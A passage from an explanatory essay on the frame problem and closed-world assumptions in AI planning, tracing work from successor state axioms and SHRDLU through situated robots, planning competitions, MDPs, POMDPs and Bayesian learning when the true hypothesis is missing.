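*F(after a) ⇔ a makes F true, or (F(before a) and a does not make F false)*

When Bob enters, the action is neither Alice entering nor Alice leaving, so the axiom reduces to "Alice is in the room afterwards if and only if she was there before". For the robot with 20 actions and 100 fluents, a designer needs 100 successor state axioms, 20 precondition axioms and the assumption about action names, instead of up to 2,000 frame axioms. Each successor state axiom is longer than a frame axiom, but its length depends only on the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

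McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS had the same form as Reiter's, with "adds" and "deletes" in place of "makes true" and "makes false". But it described the contents of a database, whereas Reiter's describes the room. Reiter's axiom assumes that the list of effects is complete, but it doesn't require complete information about the initial state. If a program has no information about whether Alice was in the room before Bob entered, it still has none afterwards.

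Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, argues that successor state axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem. An "inferential" part remains, because a program may still have to carry each unchanged fact through every step of a plan. Schubert had shown that a program with the right closure axioms can sometimes avoid this by looking up a fact's last known value and assuming it still holds, as STRIPS did. He proved that for some facts this gives exactly the conclusions that logic supports.

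### How the frame default recovered

After the Yale result, many researchers doubted that defaults could solve the frame problem. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested Reiter's frame default, since their version in default logic used McCarthy's abnormalities instead. By 1987, nobody else had tried the frame default on a specific example either, and no software was known to reason with defaults.

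In that year, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that PROLOG rules with negation as failure behave like Reiter's defaults. The frame default for the room becomes "x is in the room afterwards if x was there before and there is no proof that x is outside afterwards". PROLOG could have run such a rule in 1980, but nobody had thought to use it this way. But given the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", PROLOG loops until it runs out of memory. *Answer set solvers*, which use search methods from fast programs for propositional logic, return both solutions, p without q and q without p. These solutions are called answer sets and correspond to Reiter's extensions.

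Writing the theory as rules also removes the unintended model from the Yale scenario. The classical axiom "if the gun is loaded, shooting kills" also implies that if the person survives, the gun was not loaded, and the unintended model depends on this reverse inference. A rule in an answer set program works in only one direction, a change that Lifschitz traces to work by Hudson Turner. The rule can be used to derive that the person is dead, but not that the gun was unloaded. No other rule makes the gun unloaded during the wait, so the frame default keeps it loaded and the person dies.

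The most demanding early use of the frame default was in the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the Shuttle in space. The program, described by Monica Nogueira and colleagues in 2001, worked out whether the Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of the system had failed. Under one of its rules, a frame default, a wire keeps its value unless there is proof that the value has changed. The designers had a good reason to choose defaults over explanation closure, which is hard to extend to indirect effects. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and everything else follows from rules about how the device works. Explanation closure would need a list of every action that could change a wire's value, however long the chain from switch to wire.

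### A fire alarm

The successor state axiom for the room is correct only if it lists every action that can result in someone leaving. Suppose the theory includes an action for the fire alarm ringing. Alice is in the room, the alarm rings, and everyone goes outside. A program that applies the axiom will conclude that Alice is still in the room, because the axiom doesn't list the alarm ringing as a way to leave.

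Recording Alice's walking out as a second action after the ringing would make the theory right about where she is. It wouldn't help a program that has to predict the result of the alarm, because the program is given only the ringing. The designer can repair the axiom by adding the alarm to the actions that empty the room, but then has to do the same for a gas leak, a bomb threat and any other event that makes people leave.

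The frame default makes the same wrong prediction, because the program cannot prove that Alice is outside. If a camera then shows the empty room, its report proves that Alice has gone, and the program using the frame default withdraws its conclusion. Adding the same report to the successor state theory produces a contradiction. Defaults are therefore easier to correct, but they are no better at predicting an effect that nobody has written down.

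If the theory has no term for the alarm, the designer can't write the repair. The version of the situation calculus that Brachman and Levesque present has "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events", so in the theory nothing has happened since Bob entered. Schubert said explicitly that his method was for predictable settings without "booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes". Lormand (1998) objects in *Frame Problem* that Reiter's approach avoids large numbers of axioms by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, which assume that a program knows every possible cause of an effect, or every event that has occurred.

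The missing alarm is an instance of the *ramification problem*, the problem of specifying all the consequences of an action, including the indirect ones. Opening the fire door sets off the alarm, and the alarm empties the room. As Lee and colleagues observe, even moving a desk across a study can have any number of trivial consequences. Designers can avoid listing them under each action by stating general laws and deriving the consequences, as in the RCS Advisor. In one of Schubert's examples, a robot picks up a blue box with a cup in it and walks to another place. Schubert uses a general law that anything a robot carries moves with it, including things inside other things. He proves that the cup has moved, the box is still blue, and a doormat elsewhere has stayed where it was, without needing an axiom about how walking affects cups. But someone had to write the law about carrying, and someone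 would also have to write a law that covers the alarm.

The *qualification problem* is the corresponding problem for preconditions. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. The "only if" is usually harmless, but the "if" is risky because it implies that the robot can pick up a light object that someone has glued to the table. Lee and colleagues give the example of everything that could stop an aircraft from taking off, but they don't think the problem is severe in practice, because ground engineers looking for a fault don't have to think about the weather or a blocked runway. That is reasonable partly because other people check the weather and the runway. McCarthy's "unless something prevents it" similarly shortens a program's list of preconditions, but the program still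 depends on someone else to notice obstacles such as the glue.

### Knowing what is relevant

Shanahan considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and this is true of the problem that McCarthy and Hayes posed in 1969. The solutions let a program work out what stays the same without a separate axiom for every action and fact, but a designer must first specify what changes each fact. Philosophers, who began writing about the frame problem in the late 1970s, were mostly concerned with how a mind or a machine could know which of its beliefs an action affects.

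Daniel Dennett illustrated this in his essay *Cognitive Wheels* with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that information but failed to infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions in advance. When the bomb goes off, this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

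A successor state axiom would help the first robot if a law about carrying applies to wagons. The second robot would no longer have to prove that the walls keep their colour, because the axiom for colour mentions only painting and dyeing. But the third robot has to choose which of many true conclusions to spend time on, and none of the logical methods was designed to make that choice.

Jerry Fodor argued that the choice has no fixed boundary, because any belief might turn out to bear on any other. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Shanahan gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it has uncovered a patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then need further rules to recognise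 the context, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw as leading to an endless regress. One reply is that people also stop thinking too early and make mistakes. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people decide where to stop, and they usually do much better than Dennett's robots.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so unplugging the fridge changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. Shanahan replies that logic can represent this change in a single short statement, so it is no obstacle to the technical solutions. But the example does show that "most things don't change" is true only in a sensible vocabulary, which the designer has to choose before writing any axioms.

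McDermott and Hayes objected that these questions had nothing to do with the original frame problem. Lormand agrees that the resemblance is superficial, but adds that anyone who wants to explain human thought as computation still has to answer them. Shanahan notes that the philosophers' objections don't affect researchers who only want to build more useful programs, since their programs don't have to match human intelligence. These researchers can pick a task whose facts and causes they can list themselves.

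## Why did AI researchers keep choosing closed problems?

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the term *micro-world* for a task small enough to describe completely. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), they called a micro-world "a fairyland", so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. They planned to build a collection of micro-worlds and eventually to "knit them together" into a system with common sense.

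### A table, a box and some blocks

The best-known micro-world is the *blocks world*. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wanted to write a program that understood English, and he needed a subject for its conversations. His program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated one-handed robot on a display screen, with a table, a box, and some toy blocks and pyramids in front of it. A person typed commands and questions, and the program moved the blocks and typed replies.

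Winograd closed almost everything a designer could close in SHRDLU's simulated world. The set of physical objects was fixed, and only the robot could change anything. Its hand had three basic actions: move, grasp and let go. It lifted objects with an imaginary magnet, and they never rotated. An object rested on whatever was directly below its centre of gravity, so the program could not recognise that two blocks were holding up a third laid across them. SHRDLU also used the closed world assumption in its strict sense, because it recorded the top of a block as clear exactly when its database had no entry for anything resting there.

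Within these limits, SHRDLU could plan a whole sequence of actions before moving anything. If a person told it to pick up a block while its hand was full, it looked for a free space on the table and planned to put the first object there. If something was on top of the requested block, it planned to move that too, which could mean clearing yet another object. It also stored the reason for each larger action, with "because you asked me to" always the final reason, so it could explain why it had moved a pyramid.

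Minsky and Papert advised their readers to be sceptical of SHRDLU's published conversation. They wrote that the vocabulary was thin and that the conversation worked because the person typing stayed within what the program could understand, which means the user was helping to keep the world closed.

Minsky and Papert defended micro-worlds with the example of an engineer studying a mechanical system. The engineer first assumes perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then predict, absurdly, that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency. The engineer keeps the model, recognises the absurdity as a sign of a real resonance near that frequency, and builds another model, with damping, to study it. The crude model is useful because the engineer knows where it goes wrong, but that knowledge isn't in the model. Minsky and Papert regarded getting programs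 to use simple models without being misled by them as a central problem of AI.

### Could anyone join the micro-worlds together?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought the plan rested on a confusion. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they distinguish a "universe", a set of related facts, from a "world", an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. The business world and the theatre are worlds in this sense. Each develops one part of the everyday world that people already share. Someone who starts work in a shop, for example, already understands what customers are and why they want things. The blocks world has no such background. If researchers joined it to a hundred similar domains, they would have more facts but still none of the human concerns that make the facts matter.

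The Dreyfuses wrote this in 1988, when nobody had managed to combine micro-worlds into anything like common sense. Winograd himself had lost faith in the approach and was teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger to computer science students. This is good evidence that the programme had stalled. The Dreyfuses also made the stronger claim that it could never succeed, which depended on a view they took from Heidegger and Wittgenstein that common sense is mostly skill and may not consist of facts and rules at all. Language models have since picked up a lot of common sense from text, without combining micro-worlds. This is evidence that hand-written facts are not the only route to common sense, as the Dreyfuses expected. They had also argued that neural networks deserved another chance.

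James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, had a more practical objection. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, whether AI deserved its money, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey, with several replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He admired SHRDLU, but pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and these were barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. He expected a "combinatorial explosion" to defeat the same methods in any much larger domain, because the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows so fast. For example, three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million, even ignoring where on the table each stack is.

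Lighthill was, in effect, asking researchers to replace toy closed problems with useful closed ones. He found that programs worked when their designers had built in detailed knowledge of one domain. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and he expected progress to come from specialised work of this kind. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that basic research had its own aim of finding the general mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour. British academics and funders nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

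### Acting without a plan

In the 1980s, researchers in laboratories began to question planning itself. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and used the machine's sensors to judge which step the users had reached. It could detect a pressed button or an open cover, but it could not hear the users discussing what an instruction meant. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something that happened to fit the plan, the system carried on as if nothing were wrong. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that people use plans as resources rather than simply executing them. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but has to respond to the current once in the water.

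Philip Agre and David Chapman, two graduate students at MIT, built a program on a similar idea. In *Pengi* (1987), they accepted that people often make and follow plans, but argued that people are continually deciding what to do now, whether or not they have a plan. Their program plays Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*).

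A classical planner would give each bee a name and a position, then search for a sequence of moves. Pengi picks things out by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick". A simulated visual system finds whatever fits each role, and a fixed network of simple rules turns the result into the next move. If one bee stops chasing and another starts, the same rules apply without Pengi having to detect the switch. Pengi also makes no plan, so it doesn't have to replan when a bee turns unexpectedly.

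Agre later criticized Pengi for looking down on the game, Pengo, from above, as if from infinitely far away, with no location of its own. Any part of the screen might therefore matter at any time, and the program constantly had to decide where to look. It could keep track of an individual object only by following it across the screen. Agre had found a similar flaw in an earlier program of his own, which worked in a blocks world where the blocks had their names written on them. Pengo is also as closed as the blocks world in that its designers had fixed every kind of object and every rule of movement, and Pengi had no role for anything else.

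Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, applied the argument to real robots. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) explains that Herbert had no central model of the offices and no plan. It ran many simple behaviours at once, each connecting some of its sensors to some of its motors. One set of behaviours steered it around obstacles. Another used a laser to line it up with a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when its own behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert would therefore grip a can that a person put in its hand and carry on, although no one had programmed it to take cans from people.

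Herbert would have handled the painter's ladder that the parcel robot couldn't handle in the earlier example. It needed no term for ladders, because its range sensors responded to anything solid in the way. But it couldn't have delivered the parcel. It did not represent one person's can as different from another's, so nobody could ask it to fetch a particular can or leave one alone. Its designers had also built in what counted as success, and Herbert couldn't detect that someone was still using a can, just as SHRDLU couldn't detect a fire.

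Brooks also thought that micro-worlds hid most of the difficulty. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a researcher who describes a chair to a program as something a person can sit or stand on has already done the hard part, which is to look at a real room and leave out everything that doesn't matter. The program only has to search through what remains.

### The planners' defence

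Nils Nilsson, who had helped design STRIPS, answered the "action-without-planning" school in his 1990 foreword to *Readings in Planning*, edited by Allen, Hendler and Tate. He wrote that people know from their own experience that effective action requires planning. He thought researchers who started with insect-like robots seemed to be assuming that AI must repeat evolution, including the long ages that produced only "dull animals which made no plans". He preferred to try building thinking machines directly. He conceded that a robot sometimes has no time to plan, and he expected future systems to combine deliberate reasoning with built-in reactions.

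Kaelbling (1987) argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that following a plan without checking the results is acceptable for robots doing simple tasks in carefully engineered domains, but not for more intelligent agents in unconstrained ones.

The philosopher John Pollock gave the fullest defence of the simplifications. In *Planning Agents*, he said that planning researchers had traditionally assumed that the planner begins with all the relevant knowledge and that nothing important happens except through its own actions. These assumptions made the problem tractable, and researchers learned a lot about how a program can find a plan. He wrote that everyone agreed the assumptions would eventually have to be dropped. Physics teaching is a good precedent, since students first learn about motion without friction.

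But Pollock also saw why the job was harder than removing one assumption after another. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, and a designer would normally leave this out of the description of the action. If the cat is balanced on a board that will collapse under any more weight, the added weight is the most important effect. To know which effects to include, the designer has to know the problem, and often has to nearly solve it, which makes the planner unnecessary. Pollock concluded that a planner has to be able to stop and reason about the world while it plans. Leaving out friction is different because a physicist knows in advance that it is missing, whereas the user of a closed formulation has no list of what it leaves out.

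Pollock wrote this a quarter of a century after STRIPS, and described work on relaxing the two assumptions as still in its relative infancy. The intellectual defence explains why researchers began with closed problems, but not fully why they stayed with them for so long.

### Machines, money and the Cold War

Lighthill gives limited computer power as one reason why robots of the time worked on chessboards and table tops. He also reports researchers' argument that games let them concentrate on the interesting part of a problem without wasting effort on inessential detail. Agre adds that computer vision and robotics were very poor in those years. Puzzles and theorems let researchers study reasoning without waiting for a machine that could see. Puzzles are also attractive because their descriptions can include everything that affects the answer.

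Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, offered a much broader explanation in *The Closed World* (1996). He uses the phrase for the Cold War vision of the whole globe as one technical system that commanders could watch and control through computers. This cultural sense is unrelated to the assumption about missing database entries. One of his examples is Igloo White, an American operation during the Vietnam War in which aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and computers in Thailand turned the signals into targets for bombers. The North Vietnamese responded by playing recordings of truck engines to the sensors. Edwards argues that the same military institutions and ideas about command shaped early computing and AI.

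Minsky and Papert acknowledge support from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and the early laboratories depended on it. Edwards's interpretation is that this money made researchers prefer closed problems, but some of the evidence points the other way. ARPA funded work on closed problems in 1972 and on more open ones fifteen years later. It also supported the laboratory where the dissidents worked, as Chapman acknowledges in his thesis (1990). Agre had a fellowship from a foundation that existed to support military research, and he spent months of it reading phenomenology and literary theory. He recalled that ARPA and the AI community took up "reactive planning" soon after the Pengi paper, because the armed forces had become interested in robots for unpredictable battlefields. He suspected that this helped to make the paper popular, and admitted that he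 couldn't tell whether military thinking had influenced him too.

### How criticism became more formalism

Agre, who eventually left AI for the social sciences, came to think that the main obstacle was how the field handled disagreement. AI researchers judged an idea by whether someone could build a working program from it. When he told colleagues that people don't run their daily lives by planning, they challenged him to use his alternative to write a program that solved problems better than theirs. To get a hearing for his criticism of formalisation, he therefore had to choose a problem, define it formally and decide what the program would represent.

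The ambiguity of the word "planning" added to the problem. Technically, a plan is a data structure that a system executes much like a computer program, but in everyday use "planning" can cover any orderly behaviour. A critic who denied that people follow plans in the technical sense therefore seemed to be saying that their behaviour had no order, and one who built a different kind of system would be told that it, too, could be described as planning. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the symbolic side, disputing the claim that fast interaction with a changing world resists symbolic explanation.

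Agre was describing his own experience, mostly at one laboratory, and he wrote as a disappointed reformer. But other people's accounts support part of what he says. Papert's reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, dismisses Dreyfus's conclusions as banal because taxi drivers and Papert's "maiden Aunt Agatha" already believed them. It also attacks the quality of his arguments. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, was not an ally of Dreyfus, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote him as writing in his history of the field that the published answers had "simply not engaged" Dreyfus's central objection.

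As a remedy, Agre proposed a "critical technical practice", in which researchers would keep building systems but treat the systems' failures as clues to mistaken assumptions. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains that Agre regarded AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form, with metaphors and assumptions inherited from particular periods of history. Agre himself kept using formal methods. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) presented tools for formally describing how agents' habits and conventions simplify their surroundings. For example, a cook who always returns the knife to the same place needs less information and planning.

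### Competitions need a fixed problem

The international planning competitions gave researchers another reason to keep their problems closed. Organisers give every planner the same PDDL file, and a plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal according to that file. The organisers can then compare how many problems each planner solves, how quickly, and with how many actions. A planner would get no credit for checking whether the file had left out a relevant fact, such as a locked door. The blocks world, which SHRDLU had used three decades earlier, was one of the competition's test domains in 2000.

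Organisers of planning competitions needed fixed problems to tell whether one planner was better than another or had just been given an easier task, and benchmarks for language-model agents require them for the same reason. The competitions' rules are documented, but their effect on what researchers chose to study is harder to establish. The competitions can't have started the habit of choosing closed problems, which was already decades old. They probably helped to sustain it, because researchers could show a faster planner's improvement in a table of results, but there was no event for better ways to notice missing facts.

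In 2004 the organisers added a track in which actions had several possible outcomes with stated probabilities. The winner was FF-Replan, which its designers, Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, described in a 2007 paper. It ignored the probabilities and planned as though each action had a single outcome. When something else happened, it made a new plan from there. This worked well partly because the competition's simulator drew every unexpected outcome from those listed in the file, so FF-Replan never reached a state it couldn't represent.

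## Does adding probability open the world?

A planner that uses the probabilities FF-Replan ignored can prepare only for outcomes someone has listed, such as a push that fails. If no one has listed an alarm as a possible outcome of the push, the planner can't prepare for it.

### Chances attached to a list

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

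- **S** is the set of states, and **A** is the set of actions.
- **P(s, a, s′)** is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- **R(s, a)** is the reward that action a brings straight away, on average, when the agent takes it in state s.
- **γ**, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total reward that the best policy can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

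*V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]*

The sum runs over every s′ in S. Suppose pushing a parcel into room 214 succeeds 90% of the time, earning a reward of 10, and otherwise leaves the parcel where it is. If delivery ends the task and γ is 0.9, then V = 9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V, so V is about 9.89.

An MDP relaxes several assumptions of classical planning. Actions can have uncertain outcomes, and rewards can depend on what happens along the way. The world can also change for reasons other than the agent's actions. If colleagues sometimes carry parcels to another room, a designer can count how often this happens and include that frequency in the transition probabilities P without knowing who moved the parcels or why. The designer therefore doesn't need to list every cause of change, but the model must still include every possible result.

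*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) states that, for every state and action, the probabilities of all the next states in the set of states S must add up to 1. This rule closes the list of possible results because it leaves no probability for an event outside S.

Like the STRIPS plan monitor, a robot with this model keeps pushing when the painter's ladder blocks the way. The model treats each failed push as an ordinary failure, and the best action stays the same because the state hasn't changed. Under the model, five failures in a row should happen only once in 100,000 attempts, but the computed value is still 9.89, so the robot pushes a sixth time.

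### Looking for a parcel in two rooms

In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. In lecture slides, Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, construct one by adding two things to an MDP: a finite set of possible observations, and a function O(a, s, o) that gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s. The agent keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

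*b′(s′) ∝ O(a, s′, o) Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s)*

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. POMDPs came from operations research. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presented them to AI researchers as a way to find good strategies "given a complete model of the environment".

Unlike a classical planner, a POMDP can represent that a parcel is either at reception or in the mail room. Suppose a robot gives each place a probability of 50%, and its camera misses a parcel one time in ten. A colleague has taken the parcel to room 212, which isn't one of the model's states. The robot looks around reception, sees nothing, and lowers the probability of reception to 9%. Then it looks around the mail room, sees nothing, and is back at 50% for each. It can go back and forth like this indefinitely. The model gave each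 round of two empty looks only a 10% chance, which is a good reason to doubt the model, but the robot discards that information when it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The designer could add a third state, "somewhere else". Even if that state has a prior probability of only 1%, the robot can work out what has happened.

| Rounds of empty looks | "Somewhere else", prior 1% | "Somewhere else", prior 0 |
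|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 9% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 91% | 0 |

The right-hand column stays at zero because of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

*P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)*

If P(h) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any evidence to which the rule applies. If the camera never missed a parcel, two empty looks would be impossible under the two-room model, so P(e) would also be 0 and the rule would be undefined.

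A catch-all state for "somewhere else" works well here because it clearly predicts that the robot will find the parcel in neither room. Bayes' rule requires every hypothesis to assign a probability to what the robot observes. "Something I haven't thought of is happening" assigns no particular probability to any observation, so a designer can't cover every omission by adding that hypothesis to the list.

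### Cleaning days

Suppose a robot crosses a building every morning. A shortcut through the atrium gives a reward of 10, and the long way round gives 8. On 5% of days, cleaners are working in the atrium, the robot gets stuck among their equipment, and the reward for the shortcut is −90. The robot's model has no state for cleaning days.

| Agent | What it does | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|
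| A planner that trusts the model | Takes the shortcut every day | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5 |
| A learner that averages the rewards of each route | Ends up taking the long way every day | 8 |
| An agent that can represent cleaning days | Takes the long way only on cleaning days | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9 |

The planner does worst even though its model is right on 19 days out of 20. It keeps predicting 10 a day while it receives 5.

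The learner has no state for cleaning days either, but it receives the −90. After n trips by the shortcut, k of them on cleaning days, its average for that route is 10 − 100k/n. This falls below 8 once more than one trip in 50 has been on a cleaning day. In about 92% of cases, the first cleaning day makes it switch.

Learning from experience therefore closes 3 points of the 4.9-point gap between the planner and the best agent. More experience won't close the other 1.9, because the learner stores only one number for each route, and no pair of numbers can represent "take the shortcut except on cleaning days".

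Even the 3 points depend on the reward reflecting the harm. If the robot crossed the wet floor without trouble but left tracks that someone else had to clean up, the shortcut would still earn 10 points and the learner would keep using it. The learner also has to survive its first cleaning day. If the cleaners later come on only 1% of days, the shortcut averages 9 points and is the better route again. But a learner that has stopped using it won't detect the change unless it still tries the shortcut occasionally, losing an average of 3 points a trip while cleaning is frequent.

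The agent that earns 9.9 needs both a state for cleaning days and a clue before it sets off, such as a sign it can see from reception. If cleaning days come at random and without warning, 8 is the best any agent can do.

### Small worlds and large ones

The planner omits cleaning days entirely, while the learner omits only the distinction between them and ordinary days, and so treats the shortcut as a gamble worth 5 on average. Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms of 1954 became the basis of modern Bayesian decision theory, had already separated these two kinds of omission. His "small worlds" are simplifications that neglect distinctions between states, so what looks like a definite outcome in a small world is actually a gamble. For example, a person choosing between a sedan and a convertible might treat owning the convertible as an outcome, although its worth depends on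 whether they ever get a holiday somewhere warm.

In Savage's best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. There are two states: the sixth egg is good or it is rotten. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette, Savage's solution is to split each state in two, which gives four, and the same method works for any other doubt the cook has thought of.

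Taken to the limit, the method would require a person to choose one plan for their entire life, covering every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people can't even plan a picnic that way. They have to confine each decision to a small world. He could give no general rule for choosing one, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience. In AI, the designer makes this judgement when deciding whether to include cleaning days.

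The economist Ken Binmore turned Savage's caution into a definition in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007). He calls a world small if it is feasible to always look before you leap, and large if it isn't. He argues that Bayesian decision theory is the right theory only for small worlds, where a person can work out beforehand how to respond to each piece of evidence and so never has to apply Bayes' rule to something they hadn't considered.

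*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines the size of a world relative to the decision maker. It models a person with limited memory as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and finds the best way for that machine to learn. The best method is close to Bayesian updating when the environment is simple relative to the machine, and moves away from it as the environment becomes more complex. A learner that departs from Bayes' rule may therefore be using its limited memory well.

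### When every hypothesis is wrong

*Realizability* is the condition that a learner's prior assigns nonzero probability to the process that produces the learner's observations. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant examine this condition in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

Bayesian learning has some value even when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose each forecast is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A Bayesian learner's total score never falls behind a hypothesis's total by more than log(1/p), where p is the prior probability the learner gave to that hypothesis. For a prior of one in a thousand, this limit is about 7, however many forecasts there are. If one of the false hypotheses predicts well, the learner will therefore predict nearly as well.

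Good predictions don't guarantee sensible beliefs, however. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first, and each tail halves them. Because the coin is fair, the lead of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions. The learner will therefore keep switching between being more than 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads and being just as sure that it favours tails, however many tosses it sees.

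One way to get realizability is to use an enormous list of hypotheses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI. Even with a list this broad, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is on it.

This assumption is doubtful when the agent is part of its environment. A complete model of the environment would have to include the agent and the model itself, so the model would need to be bigger than the agent that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when an AIXI agent meets another one, its environment contains something that no program can compute, so the true environment is missing from even this list. AIXI also assumes that nothing in the world can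 overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations, and proves some results in its favour and some against it.

Besides size, another obstacle is that a prediction can change what it predicts. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will read the map and then build the road somewhere else. Every map will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows about the terrain. An agent that publishes traffic forecasts could face a milder version of this problem if drivers avoid the roads it predicts will be busy.

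Demski and Garrabrant also note that an agent smaller than the world could still have the right hypothesis. It might have the correct laws of physics and starting conditions but only be able to approximate their consequences. Such an agent still couldn't use the standard Bayesian method, which needs the exact probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation.

### Actions that nobody has thought of

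Halpern and colleagues worked out exactly when an agent can still learn to act well with one kind of gap in its lists. The agent knows that there may be actions it is unaware of, but has no idea what they are.

They argue that missing *states* cause no major problems if the agent knows which actions it can take. An existing algorithm, RMAX, handles them. It initially assigns the highest possible reward to every untried action, which encourages the agent to try it. After enough tries, RMAX replaces this optimistic guess with the observed frequencies and rewards. If an action leads to a new state, RMAX adds that state to the model.

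This argument requires the agent to recognise a new state as new. On a cleaning morning, the robot is at reception, and nothing in its model distinguishes that morning from any other. The robot records the −90 as one more result of taking the shortcut from reception, and RMAX settles on the long way, just as simple averaging does. Optimism about untried actions is also dangerous if one of them would wreck the robot.

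Missing *actions* are harder. Halpern and colleagues add a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. In a video game this could mean pressing random buttons, and in mathematics it could mean thinking about new methods of proof. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th exploration succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier explorations have failed. Whether the agent can learn depends on the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + …

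- If the sum is infinite, an extended version of RMAX called URMAX learns to act nearly as well as an agent that knew every action from the start.
- If the sum is finite, and no single exploration is certain to succeed, there are problems in which no algorithm can do this. Knowing how many actions are missing and how much the best one pays doesn't help.

Two similar-looking formulas for D(t) show the difference. The table gives the chance that the agent still hasn't found the missing action.

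| Explorations so far | D(t) = 1/(t+1)² | D(t) = 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

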